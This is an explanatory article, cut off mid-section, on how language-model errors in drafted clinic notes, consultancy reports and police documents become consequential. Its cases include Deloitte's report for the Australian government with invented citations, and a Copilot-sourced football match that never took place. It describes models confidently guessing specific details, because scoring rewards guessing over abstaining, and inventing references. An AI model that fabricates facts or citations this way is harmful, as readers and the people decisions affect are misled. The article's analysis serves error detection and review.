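# Language models in documentation and reporting: managing the risk, and when small errors become consequential

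## How an error in a generated document comes to matter

Large language models produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. Hospitals, police forces, consultancies and government departments now use them for paperwork such as clinic notes, police reports, consultancy reports and interview summaries. Some organisations buy a product made for the task, such as an AI scribe, which records a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. Others let staff use a general-purpose chatbot, such as Microsoft Copilot, that was not built or tested for that particular task. In both cases, a person is usually required to check the draft before signing, filing or publishing it.

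Most errors in such documents do no harm, because nobody acts on the wrong sentence. A few do serious harm, and the sentences containing them may look as routine as the rest. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026), an article on a news site for physicians, describes a physician assistant on medical leave with a serious illness who found wrong dates of symptom onset in notes drafted by AI scribes. Other clinicians had copied inaccuracies into their own notes, and the record came under scrutiny just when the physician assistant needed it for short-term disability. The only source for the story is an anonymous Reddit post, but every event in it is ordinary in a clinic.

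### How a model drafts, summarises and reformats

Developers build a language model in two stages, according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next words across a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts it to follow instructions. In *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of AI scribes for clinicians, Kuhn (2026) explains how the finished model writes. The software splits the text so far into small units, turns them into numbers, calculates which unit is likely to come next and adds it, then repeats the process until it reaches a stopping point. This process produces plausible text without checking whether it is true, though a product can add a search or a second check around the model.

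Drafting, summarising and reformatting all use this loop, but differ in what the user supplies. A user who asks for a letter in one line supplies hardly any facts, so the model fills in the details from patterns in its training text. For a summary, the user supplies a source for the model to condense. For reformatting, the user supplies a source and a template, as when the model turns a transcript of a consultation into a clinic note with standard headings. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, sharply distinguishes writing such a note from transcription. A transcript only has to be faithful to what people said, but a clinical record also requires judgement about what is relevant and what the writer can safely leave out.

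A generated document can read well and still contain a wrong date. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace this to how often things are repeated in the training text. Grammar recurs everywhere, so a model learns it thoroughly. One-off details lack that repetition, and the researchers show that errors in them are unavoidable at the pre-training stage.

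*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the mathematics. It starts from the yes-or-no question of whether a piece of text is a valid output. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can use them to answer that question, so a model that seldom generated errors would also be good at telling valid text from invalid. It follows that the rate of errors in generated text is at least about twice the rate of mistakes on the yes-or-no question, less some correction terms that are often small. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has rarely seen in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the pre-trained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

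Later training is meant to remove such errors. According to the same account, it often fails because most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. The guesses also tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when only "sometime in autumn" is justified. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account from OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

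The birthday argument does not apply directly to an AI scribe, because the scribe has the patient's words in its input and need not recall them from training. But a model can still make errors about text in its input. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question and has only one D.

### Five kinds of error

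Only some of the errors in generated documents are hallucinations. Most of the examples below come from *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), for which Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at a Californian health system about the corrections they make to an AI scribe's drafts. The others come from *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories with a scribe that also uses video, and *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes.

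| Error | Meaning | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Content that the source does not support, given as if it were fact | The note describes an examination that never took place | *Beyond human ears* |
| Omission | Relevant information in the source that the document leaves out | The patient denies any history of cancer, and the note is silent on it | Guo and colleagues |
| Wrong detail | The right item with the wrong value | A strength of 145 mg becomes 160 mg | *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* |
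| Wrong attribution | A true statement attached to the wrong person | A spouse's transplant status appears as the patient's own | Guo and colleagues |
| Overstated certainty | A possibility that turns into a fact | The doctor says "possibly", and the note gives a definite diagnosis | Guo and colleagues |

The kinds of error overlap. Suppose a patient tells her doctor in March that her hands went numb "around New Year", then corrects herself a few minutes later and says it was the week before Christmas. The draft note reads "Onset: 1 January". This is a wrong detail, but it is also overstated certainty, because even her first answer was vaguer than a calendar date, and a hallucination as the table defines it, because she never gave that date. MDLinx describes the same kind of error, in which "around Christmas" becomes a specific day. Careful researchers could classify this error differently,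 which is partly why published error rates differ. Some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies.

An error is major if, left uncorrected, it could change a decision about a person or a policy. Whether "1 January" is a major error depends on how people later use the note, which a reader can't tell from the note itself.

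### Draft, review, record, downstream use, correction

The wrong date can enter the *draft* at several points. An AI scribe records sound, transcribes it and turns the transcript into a note. Each stage works only from the output of the one before, so a slip in the transcript carries through to the note. In this example, the transcript is probably correct and the error enters when the software writes the note. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that drafts can keep an earlier version of the patient's story unless someone explicitly restates the later one. Errors can also start before the software is involved. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a study of simulated consultations, followed 20 mistakes by interpreters through two products. One product carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. The products carried over eight and ten of the ten mistakes in interpreting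 the patient's speech, but only three and two of the ten in interpreting the clinician's. The samples are tiny, but the gap is large, and a date of onset is the sort of fact that only the patient supplies.

The next step is human *review*, in which a person checks the draft before it goes on file. The share of errors in a draft that the check finds is its detection rate. "Onset: 1 January" is hard for a reviewer to catch because it is grammatical, plausible and similar to something the patient did say. A doctor who reads it at the end of the day can compare it only with memory, unless the clinic keeps the recording or an audit trail (a stored record of what the model wrote, what a person changed and which source the text came from). Kuhn warns that fluent prose may itself discourage scrutiny, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call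 automation bias. Omissions are probably even harder to catch, because there is no wrong sentence to notice. How many errors reviewers catch has to be measured by experiment.

Once the doctor signs the draft, it becomes part of the record, and the doctor is responsible for every line, regardless of who or what wrote it. A neurologist then copies the history, including the date of onset, into a new note, and a physiotherapist copies it from the neurologist's note. By summer, four notes give 1 January as the onset, and they look like separate observations even though they all repeat the first note.

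*Downstream use* is any later use of a document, including uses its author did not foresee. For medical records, MDLinx lists disability claims, workers' compensation, insurance reviews, employment accommodations and legal proceedings. Suppose the patient applies for disability insurance benefits from the US government. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 18-1p* (2018) is a ruling on how officials determine when a disability began. They look for the earliest date on which the claimant met both the legal definition of disability and the non-medical conditions for the benefit, which is not the same as the date of the first symptom. But they do weigh symptoms, the course of the illness and the claimant's own statements, and they find much of this in clinic notes.

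The claimant must also show that she became disabled before her insured status ran out. If it ran out on 31 December, the note puts the start of her illness one day too late. *Vidrine v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2023), a federal case in Texas that did not involve AI, shows that a claim can depend on this timing. For a different benefit, the agency had found the claimant disabled from August 2019, five months after the insured period ended. The court ruled for the claimant because the agency's judge had not developed the evidence needed to determine when the disability began.

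Other claims are less sensitive to the date of onset. Supplemental Security Income, the other main federal disability benefit, pays nothing for the month of application or any earlier month, so a date of onset several months back may change nothing. Under disability insurance, a wrong date does not always defeat a claim. Officials can settle on a date earlier than the first medical record, and they may also ask family, friends or former employers. However, the ruling provides for asking these people when further medical evidence is unavailable and officials cannot reasonably infer the date from what they have. If four notes in the file all give 1 January, officials can reasonably infer that date even though it is wrong, and the claimant bears the burden of proof.

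Patients can ask for a correction under US privacy rules for health data, but a clinic may refuse to amend a record it did not create, with an exception that depends on the originator, according to the text that the law firm Bricker Graydon reproduces in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. So the patient may have to go back to wherever the date was first recorded wrongly. The liability insurer MICA tells doctors in *Requests for Amending Medical Records* that a clinic must respond but need not agree, and that it has 60 days to act, or up to 90 if it explains the delay in writing. A benefit claim may well be decided before then. If the clinic agrees, the rules on accepted requests require it at least to identify the affected records and append or link to the amendment, so "1 January" can stay on the page with a correction attached. If the clinic refuses, the patient may file a statement of disagreement,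 or ask that her request and the refusal accompany future disclosures of the disputed information, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020).

### From the sentence to the document

Error rates can sound reassuring or alarming depending on the unit. Let p be the chance that any one sentence is wrong and n the number of sentences. Each sentence is right with probability 1 − p, all n are right with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one error in the document is

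1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 40, this probability is 33%, so a tool that gets 99 sentences in 100 right would still put at least one error into about one note in three. The probability is about 4% at p = 0.1% and 87% at p = 5%.

These figures hold only if errors are independent, so that one wrong sentence doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong, but real errors clump. A bad microphone causes errors throughout a consultation, and confusion over who is speaking can put several of the husband's symptoms into the wife's history. Take 100 notes of 40 sentences each, with 40 wrong sentences among the 4,000. If the errors are independent, about 33 notes contain at least one. If they always come four to a note, only ten notes contain errors. The average number of errors per note is the same, but there are fewer bad notes and each is worse. The 40 errors could all fall in one note or be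 spread over 40, so the independent figure is near the top of the possible range. Because errors clump, a reviewer who finds one has reason to read the rest of the note more slowly.

Errors also cluster by subject. In the simulated medication histories, the scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, about 2%. Ten were omissions and 36 were wrong content. Of the 36, nine were dates of birth, ten concerned products that combine two drugs, and three concerned the blood-pressure drug lercanidipine. Because 22 of the 36 were in these three narrow categories, the overall 2% rate is a poor guide to the risk in any of them.

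The formula has no universal value for p either. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that the number of errors varied considerably between products, and *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The formula also gives every error the same weight, whether it is a misspelt street name or a wrong date.

### What a review is worth

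To see when checking pays, one needs the consequences as well as the error rate. The following simple model is this reference's own, and every figure in it is invented:

benefit of review = chance of the error × detection rate × chance that someone acts on it × cost if they do

A wrong date can matter more in a note that supports a benefit claim than in a private memo that its author may glance at again.

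| | Private memo | Benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong date | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that someone acts on it | 1% | 50% |
| Cost if they do | $50 | $20,000 |
| Benefit of review | $0.006 | $120 |
| Cost of review | $3 | $3 |

Checking the memo costs 500 times what it saves, but checking the note for the claim saves 40 times its cost. The error and detection rates are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the chance of action and the cost of the error, in the third and fourth rows. At these rates, a $3 check breaks even when the chance of action times the cost reaches $250, as with a 50% chance of a $500 loss or a 1% chance of a $25,000 loss.

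The person who signs a clinic note seldom knows which column it belongs in. If one note in 100 ends up in a claim like this and the rest are like memos, the average benefit of checking a note is about $1.20, and on these numbers alone the clinic should not bother. At one in 40, checking becomes worthwhile. A clinic that has never asked how often its notes reach benefit agencies can't know whether it should check them. It may have little reason to ask, since the clinic pays the $3 for each check and the patient bears the $20,000.

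This calculation makes review look less valuable than it is because it counts only one error, whereas a read-through might catch several. It also makes review look more valuable than it is by treating the chance of catching an error as unrelated to the chance that someone acts on it. A plausible wrong date is both harder for a reviewer to spot and easier for an official to rely on, so the errors that slip through are likely to be worse than average. Review also removes only part of the loss. In the claim column, the expected cost is $200 with no check and $80 after a check that finds 60% of errors. If $80 per note is still too much, reducing it further requires a better tool or a separate check of the date with the patient before the claim goes in.

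### What "low stakes" means

A useful definition of "low-stakes" comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only the average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system matters. If the system misbehaves, its developers notice and retrain it "before anything irreversibly bad happens". This definition is more useful than the common one, since people often call a document low-stakes when they mean that it is short, internal or unappealing to write.

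In the formal version, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, the latency k is the number of decisions the system makes before training can take account of a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, within some constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, a hundred times as many decisions allows only ten times the loss, so the allowed average loss per decision shrinks. This bound is useful only while ρk, the damage the system can do before anyone fixes it, is small compared with the total value at stake.

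Christiano used these terms to isolate a research problem, but they also apply to paperwork if each document counts as a decision and "retraining" covers any repair to the tool, the template or the routine around them. The private memo passes the test because ρ is $50 and its author can fix it in a minute. The clinic note may look just as routine, but it can fail the test in several ways.

When an error can't be reversed, a single document matters and ρ is large, even if the documents are good on average. A claimant who wins on appeal may recover the money but will still have gone months without it. In *Vidrine*, the court ruled in 2023 on a disability that the agency dated to 2019.

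An error may also go unnoticed. Christiano's condition depends on feedback, and a wrong date that no one spots produces none, so k has no limit. Even an error that someone spots may teach the organisation nothing, because a doctor who replaces "1 January" with the right date and signs has corrected one note without changing the tool. Users' own wariness does not make up for the missing feedback. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 graduate student workers, most of whom kept using language models despite recognising their flaws. It describes a cycle in which a user meets a failure, adopts some precaution and then finds reasons to tolerate the remaining risk, until another failure starts the cycle again. Doctors may behave differently from students, but if they follow the same cycle, errors they never see will not make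 them more careful.

The last way an error comes to matter is repetition. A human typist's mistakes are mostly particular to that typist, while one product may draft notes for hundreds of doctors with the same weakness in each. If it drafts 500 notes a day, 2% contain a wrong date of onset, and nobody notices the pattern for 60 days, 600 notes will have wrong dates. If reviewers catch 60% of them, 240 will stay on file, spread so thinly that no single doctor has cause for alarm. Christiano allows for this kind of harm even where each decision is small, saying that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Buying a second product as a cross-check may not help much, because both can fail on the same input. Of the ten mistakes interpreters made in rendering patients' speech, eight ended up in both scribes' notes.

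## Deloitte's report for the Australian government and its false citations

In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte for an independent review of whether the Targeted Compliance Framework worked as intended. The framework consists of the rules and software that suspend people's welfare payments when they fail to meet conditions such as looking for work. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked about four works that the report cited. Lisa Burton Crawford, a legal scholar, had confirmed that two books attributed to her did not exist. One of them appeared in six footnotes, each time with a different page range.

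Deloitte attributed the errors to generative AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released under freedom of information law. Deloitte said it had used the AI at the very end of the project, for work that hardly seemed to count as writing.

### An approved tool and two late tasks

Deloitte and DEWR had discussed AI openly during the engagement. Deloitte wrote a proposal that covered the approach, the tools, the risks and how to reduce them. After an internal assessment, DEWR agreed to ChatGPT-based tools for analysing the computer code behind the welfare system. DEWR held the licence and ran the tools in its own cloud account.

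The citation errors came from what the letter calls "publishing related tasks", for which Deloitte's team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house platform, just before delivering the documents. MyAssist ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. For the first task, the team asked the model to shorten a prepared summary of *Amato*, the 2019 court challenge to Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts. For the second, the team pasted in the source list and draft citations and asked the model to complete the citations according to a style guide.

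Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to use generative AI and to check all output against the source material. According to the letter, staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, the firm's chief executive apologised to DEWR in a second letter, in which Deloitte (2025) accepted that appropriate review and oversight processes "were not followed on this occasion". Both statements can be true if someone checked the footnotes less thoroughly than the firm's rules required, but Deloitte did not identify who checked what in either letter.

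So the code analysis, which looked risky, went through a proposal and a formal assessment, but the footnotes went through neither. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, an article for human resources managers, describes this as AI use drifting beyond what the client had approved. In correspondence that DEWR (2025) released, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte had also assured the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause of the errors. Rishniw replied that no one had ever told her department that AI was the cause.

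The department had one early chance to notice a problem. Emails released separately by DEWR (2025) show that on 1 July, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of broken footnote links under the heading "formatting issues". The timetable gave Deloitte one day to fix them. Checking the links would not have exposed the worst errors, because the citations to invented books and articles had no links.

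### How completing a citation becomes writing one

Formatting a citation only rearranges facts the writer already has, while completing one adds facts. The difference is easy to miss when the writer asks for both in one sentence.

Suppose a draft footnote reads "Crawford, rule of law and welfare, 2021". A legal style guide calls for a full title, a publisher and often a page number. If the source list contains these details, the model can copy them. If not, it should leave them blank, but a request to complete the citation pushes it to fill in something likely. Federation Press is a likely publisher for an Australian book on public law, and "47–9" is a likely pair of pages. Kalai and colleagues showed that models are worst at recalling one-off details like these. The model is now generating details, although the user still thinks it is tidying up the citation.

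This is a reconstruction. The letter includes neither the prompt nor the source list, so an outsider cannot tell whether the invented books were already on the list when the team pasted it in. Two footnotes hint at wider use of chatbots than the letter describes. Their links end in fragments of a government web address followed by "+2" or "+10", which look like the source labels in a ChatGPT search answer. If they are, at least some references came from a chatbot's search.

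Many of the errors look like real facts combined incorrectly. The report credits an article by Miklos Vasarhelyi and Michael Alles to "Michael A Vasarhelyi and Miklos A Alles". It cites a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", but DEWR's checkers found a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes. It cites an article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney with the right author, journal, year and issue, but a title he never used.

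Experiments on academic references have found similar patterns. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested how accurately three frontier models wrote entries in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format, with the models' own search tools switched on. The test covered four scientific fields and three kinds of paper: popular, seldom cited, and too recent to be in the training data. The models got a moderate share of individual fields right, but fully correct entries were uncommon. Sometimes a model substituted a different work, so the author, title and venue were all wrong. At other times a single field was wrong in an otherwise good entry. The Crawford books resemble the first kind of error, and Carney's title is an example of the second.

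A model can score well per field but poorly per reference, just as a low error rate per sentence can mean a high one per document. If a reference has eight fields and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently, only 43% of references are fully correct. The real share would be higher because errors often occur together in the same reference.

The citation style probably did not contribute to the false references. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) compared how often models invented titles, authors, years, venues and identifiers across eight citation styles, and found no significant difference for any field. The largest gap between two styles was under four percentage points. Choosing a simpler style would therefore do little to reduce false references. An organisation that wants fewer of them has to make sure the details of each reference are present before a model works on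 the list, or ask the model to leave a visible gap wherever a detail is missing.

### What editing does to a document

Editing with a language model isn't safe even when the user supplies all the facts. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on long sequences of edits to real documents from 52 fields of work, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation.

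Their method doesn't need a correct answer to compare against, because each edit comes with its reverse. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then, in a fresh session, merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. The researchers use a program written for each field to score how close the result is to the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't lower it at all. Ten round trips in a row make 20 edits.

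By the end, the best three models had lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. The table gives the scores for those three and for GPT-4o, one of the models behind MyAssist. The last column counts runs in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure within 2 edits |
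|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 6.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 13.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 77.2% |

Models returned a near-perfect document in some rounds and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. These severe failures account for about 80% of the total loss. A few trials can therefore make a tool seem more reliable than it is. With GPT 5.4, about six in seven first attempts would show no severe failure. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly left it in place but got it wrong. A corrupted footnote is harder to notice than a missing one because it leaves no gap in the numbering.

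Models scored lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4 ended at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) and at 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Adding related files that the task did not need also lowered final scores, by two to eight points. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, but the tools did not help, though the researchers used only a basic set-up.

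The 14.7 score is not the share of Deloitte's footnotes that GPT-4o left intact. Deloitte's team describes two tasks rather than 20, and the researchers chose edits that reorganise a whole document, which are harder for models than local changes to the text. Tidying a footnote is closer to a local change. The scores also become outdated quickly. The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT 5.4 were 16 months apart, and newer models than GPT 5.4 have since come out. In one respect, though, the benchmark was easier than Deloitte's task. The input contained everything the model needed to restore the ledger, whereas completing a citation may require facts that are not in the input.

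### Whether the findings survived

On 22 August, the day of the first press enquiry, Deloitte initially assured DEWR that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list and "in no way" affected the substance. On 27 August, the journalist undermined that assurance by asking about the *Amato* case. The report misspelt the judge's name and quoted the judge as saying, in paragraphs 25 and 26, that a decision-maker must be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed. The court's orders contain no such words and no paragraph 25 or 26. In three places, the report also gave the case a citation number that belongs to an unrelated migration case.

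A quotation from a judge is part of a report's argument, regardless of where the error began. After a review led by its chief risk officer, Deloitte told DEWR on 26 September that it had revised the *Amato* summary in the body of the report because it "contained errors". It maintained that none of the changes affected the findings or recommendations. DEWR has publicly taken the same view, although Rishniw had warned in her letter of 8 September that the errors risked undermining "the substance and credibility" of the analysis.

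Christopher Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who raised the alarm, disagrees and holds that readers cannot trust the recommendations, according to the *Australian Financial Review*'s *Deloitte AI report* (2025). In the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), Senator Barbara Pocock demanded a full refund and said the work would fail a first-year university assessment. But she and her fellow Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne also relied on the report's substance in the release, because Deloitte had been unable to assure the government that the welfare system followed the law. The senators wanted payment suspensions to stop, and counted nearly 350,000 of them in the first quarter of 2025, affecting more than 280,000 people.

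The senators' position is more coherent than it sounds, because the report rests on two kinds of evidence. Its findings about the software draw on the code, interviews and internal documents. Outsiders can't check most of this material, but the false citations do not affect it, and both versions of the report describe poor documentation and undetected system defects. The report cites the invented works mostly in passages on law and regulation, such as what the rule of law requires of automated decisions. Readers have good reason to doubt those passages, but much less reason to doubt that the software was faulty.

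Deloitte could add that a footnote completed just before publication cannot have shaped a conclusion the team had already reached. This fairly defends the conclusion but makes the footnote look worse. If nobody on the team had read the cited book, Deloitte was telling readers that a source it had never looked at supported the claim.

Deloitte seems to have chosen its replacement references by searching for support after the fact, rather than by recovering sources the team had used. If the model had only garbled some titles, Deloitte could have restored the right ones, as it did with Carney's article. Instead, it replaced the Crawford book cited in six footnotes with a single chapter, cited without page numbers, that Crawford wrote with two colleagues. It replaced an invented article attributed to Carolyn Adams, on choice and responsibility in social security, with a real one by her on how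 the Australian Information Commissioner's office is organised, plus a second article by other people. According to *Deloitte Report for Canberra Questioned Over Suspected AI-Generated Quote*, a post by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, Crawford and her fellow legal scholar Janina Boughey said the new references did not clearly support the report's claims either. They were well placed to judge, since both co-wrote the replacement chapter and Boughey was an editor of the book it came from.

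Nobody outside Deloitte and the department appears to have re-examined the findings. Deloitte called its own review comprehensive and independent, but DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the report's web page, records that the department replaced the corrected report with another corrected version on 3 February 2026.

### What the errors cost Deloitte

In a letter of 8 September, DEWR demanded a refund of A$97,587.11 including tax, the final instalment under the contract. According to the Greens, Finance officials told a Senate hearing on 8 October that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587. That is about 22% of the contract price of roughly A$440,000 (US$290,000). Some press reports mistook the contract price for the refund.

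The larger risk to the firm was losing future work. DEWR alone had signed contracts worth almost A$25 million with Deloitte since 2021. In December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

Checking the footnotes would have taken little effort by comparison. DEWR later went through the final report's citations in a table of about 140 rows. At ten minutes a row, a plausible figure assumed for illustration, the job takes about 23 hours. The firm treated the footnotes as formatting, although the government had commissioned the report to decide what to do about a contested welfare system. In the simple model of review set out earlier, this means the chance that someone would act on the footnotes was high from the start.

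### Other reports and court filings

Other official reports have had the same problem. Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a health workforce plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador that contained false citations. The firm said it had used AI only to support a small number of the citations, and it stood by its recommendations. In one report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, 26 of 492 footnotes (about 5%) were faulty. South Africa's government withdrew a draft AI policy in which at least 6 of 67 sources (9%) were false. KPMG, one of Deloitte's main competitors, also withdrew a report.

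Ranking these documents by their percentages would be unwise. "At least 6" means that someone found six and may have stopped looking. The percentages also depend on what counts as a faulty citation. DEWR's checkers marked about a third of their rows for the Deloitte report "Review required", but many of those had only an outdated edition or a wrong year. In just over 20 rows, or about 15%, the checkers could not find the source or concluded that it did not exist.

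Material invented by AI has turned up far more often in court filings than in reports commissioned by governments. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings, where the invented material is mostly citations to cases that don't exist. It held several hundred decisions by the end of 2025. One reason for the difference is surely that lawyers file more documents than governments commission reports. Another is that opposing lawyers are paid to look up every case a filing relies on, and their side gains if one turns out to be false. No reader of a consultancy report has the same incentive to check it. DEWR accepted Deloitte's report, and the errors came out because an academic who knew the literature happened to read it. The number of court decisions therefore depends on how often people check filings as well as how often models invent material.

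### Which checks software can do

An invented reference is easier to catch than most hallucinations. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* points out that publishers' databases hold a correct value for every field of a bibliographic entry, but no such record exists for most of what a model writes. Checking a citation takes several steps, and software can do all but the last fairly well.

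| Check | Can software do it? | Example from Deloitte's report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link open? | Yes | Several links failed, but the invented books had none |
| Does the source exist? | Mostly, if a catalogue covers it | Crawford's two books and Adams's article do not |
| Do the details match the source? | Mostly, with some tolerance | The number given for *Amato* belongs to a migration case |
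| Does the quotation appear in it? | Yes, if the full text is available | The judge's words are not in the court's orders |
| Does the source support the claim? | Not reliably | Deloitte and its critics disagree about Carney's article |

The second check's reliability depends on what the catalogue covers. Deloitte cited factsheets, speeches, a policy brief and interview records, and no single database covers all of these. A failed search is strong evidence that a book from a well-known legal publisher doesn't exist, but weak evidence in the case of an obscure factsheet, which may never have been catalogued.

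Matching the details requires some judgement about what counts as an error. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, accepts the normal difference in year between a preprint and its published version. It counts any other wrong year as a false detail, along with a wrong venue or an identifier that belongs to a different work. It also warns that software which only looks for similar text will miss many of these errors, because the citation looks complete. The fields need to be checked together, because a search for the *Amato* number alone would have led to a real judgment.

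People are not obviously better at this part of the job. DEWR's checkers were looking for errors and had a table to fill in. Deloitte cited the same report by the government's ombudsman in five footnotes, each time as number 3 of 2017 instead of number 2. The checkers caught the mistake in three footnotes and passed it in the other two. They also passed both versions of a work by Rik van Berkel, which appears in one footnote as a book chapter and three footnotes later as a journal article. Five footnotes are far too few to show how well reviewers do in general, which a later section covers, but software compares two strings of text the same way every time.

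The last check requires someone who has read the source. Carney's article exists, and once Deloitte had corrected the title, the footnote would have passed the first three checks in the table. Deloitte cited the article to support building the welfare software from flexible modules. The academic who complained said that the article argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare, and so doesn't fit Deloitte's use of it. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic" and that modular software would allow more human assessment. To settle this, a reader has to understand both the article and the recommendation, and decide whether the article supports the recommendation. A language model can save time by finding the relevant passage. If it also judges whether the passage supports the recommendation, someone has to check that judgment against the article, and the model no longer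 saves them that work.

The easiest safeguard is to keep the model from writing the facts in a citation. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* proposes a program that takes a paper's identifier and fetches the reference from a bibliographic service, so the model writes none of it. This works for journal articles and less well for factsheets. For other sources, a team can save the source list before the edit and compare it with the list the model returns. Deloitte's team could have made this comparison, because it had both lists. Any title, name or page number that appears only in the returned list came from the model, and someone has to look it up before the report goes out.

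## West Midlands Police and a football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no Maccabi supporters in the ground. The city's safety advisory group, a panel of police, council officials and local politicians, had advised Villa to give them no tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. In a later report written to justify it, the force mentioned a Maccabi match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs have never played each other, and a police employee had got the reference to the match from Microsoft Copilot.

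Some news coverage went further and blamed AI for the ban itself. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* puts the error "behind" the decision, and *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) makes a similar claim. If they are right, switching off Copilot would do much to prevent another such ban.

### From a September search to an October ban

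British police forces command large events at three levels. A gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders each run one part of the operation, such as intelligence.

In a letter to Parliament, the then chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), traced the false match to 5 September 2025. That day the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to look up when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the results to the silver commander. The match went into the silver commander's plan, and the intelligence manager reported it to the first gold meeting on 17 September.

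At that stage the force meant to let away fans in. It changed its mind in October, according to Sir Andy Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, an interim letter to the Home Secretary dated 14 January 2026. His team had reviewed about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. The force changed its position after reading official Dutch reports and after an officer held a video meeting with Dutch commanders on 1 October. Those commanders had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when serious disorder broke out.

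The table combines the chronologies from Cooke, Guildford and *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of an inquiry by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee.

| Date in 2025 | Event | False match? | Inaccurate account of Amsterdam? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September | Copilot search and email | Yes | Not known |
| 17 September | First gold meeting | Yes | Not known |
| 7 October | Oral briefing to the advisory group | No | One slip, about burning flags |
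| 10 October | Gold commander's letter to the group's chair | None reported | Yes |
| 16 October | Second oral briefing; the group advises a ban | No | No |
| 24 October | Written report to the group | Yes | Yes, with further errors |

The written report came last because the chair asked for it after the decision had drawn heavy public criticism. He told the force that the group would use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

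### The eight inaccuracies

Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements in the written report.

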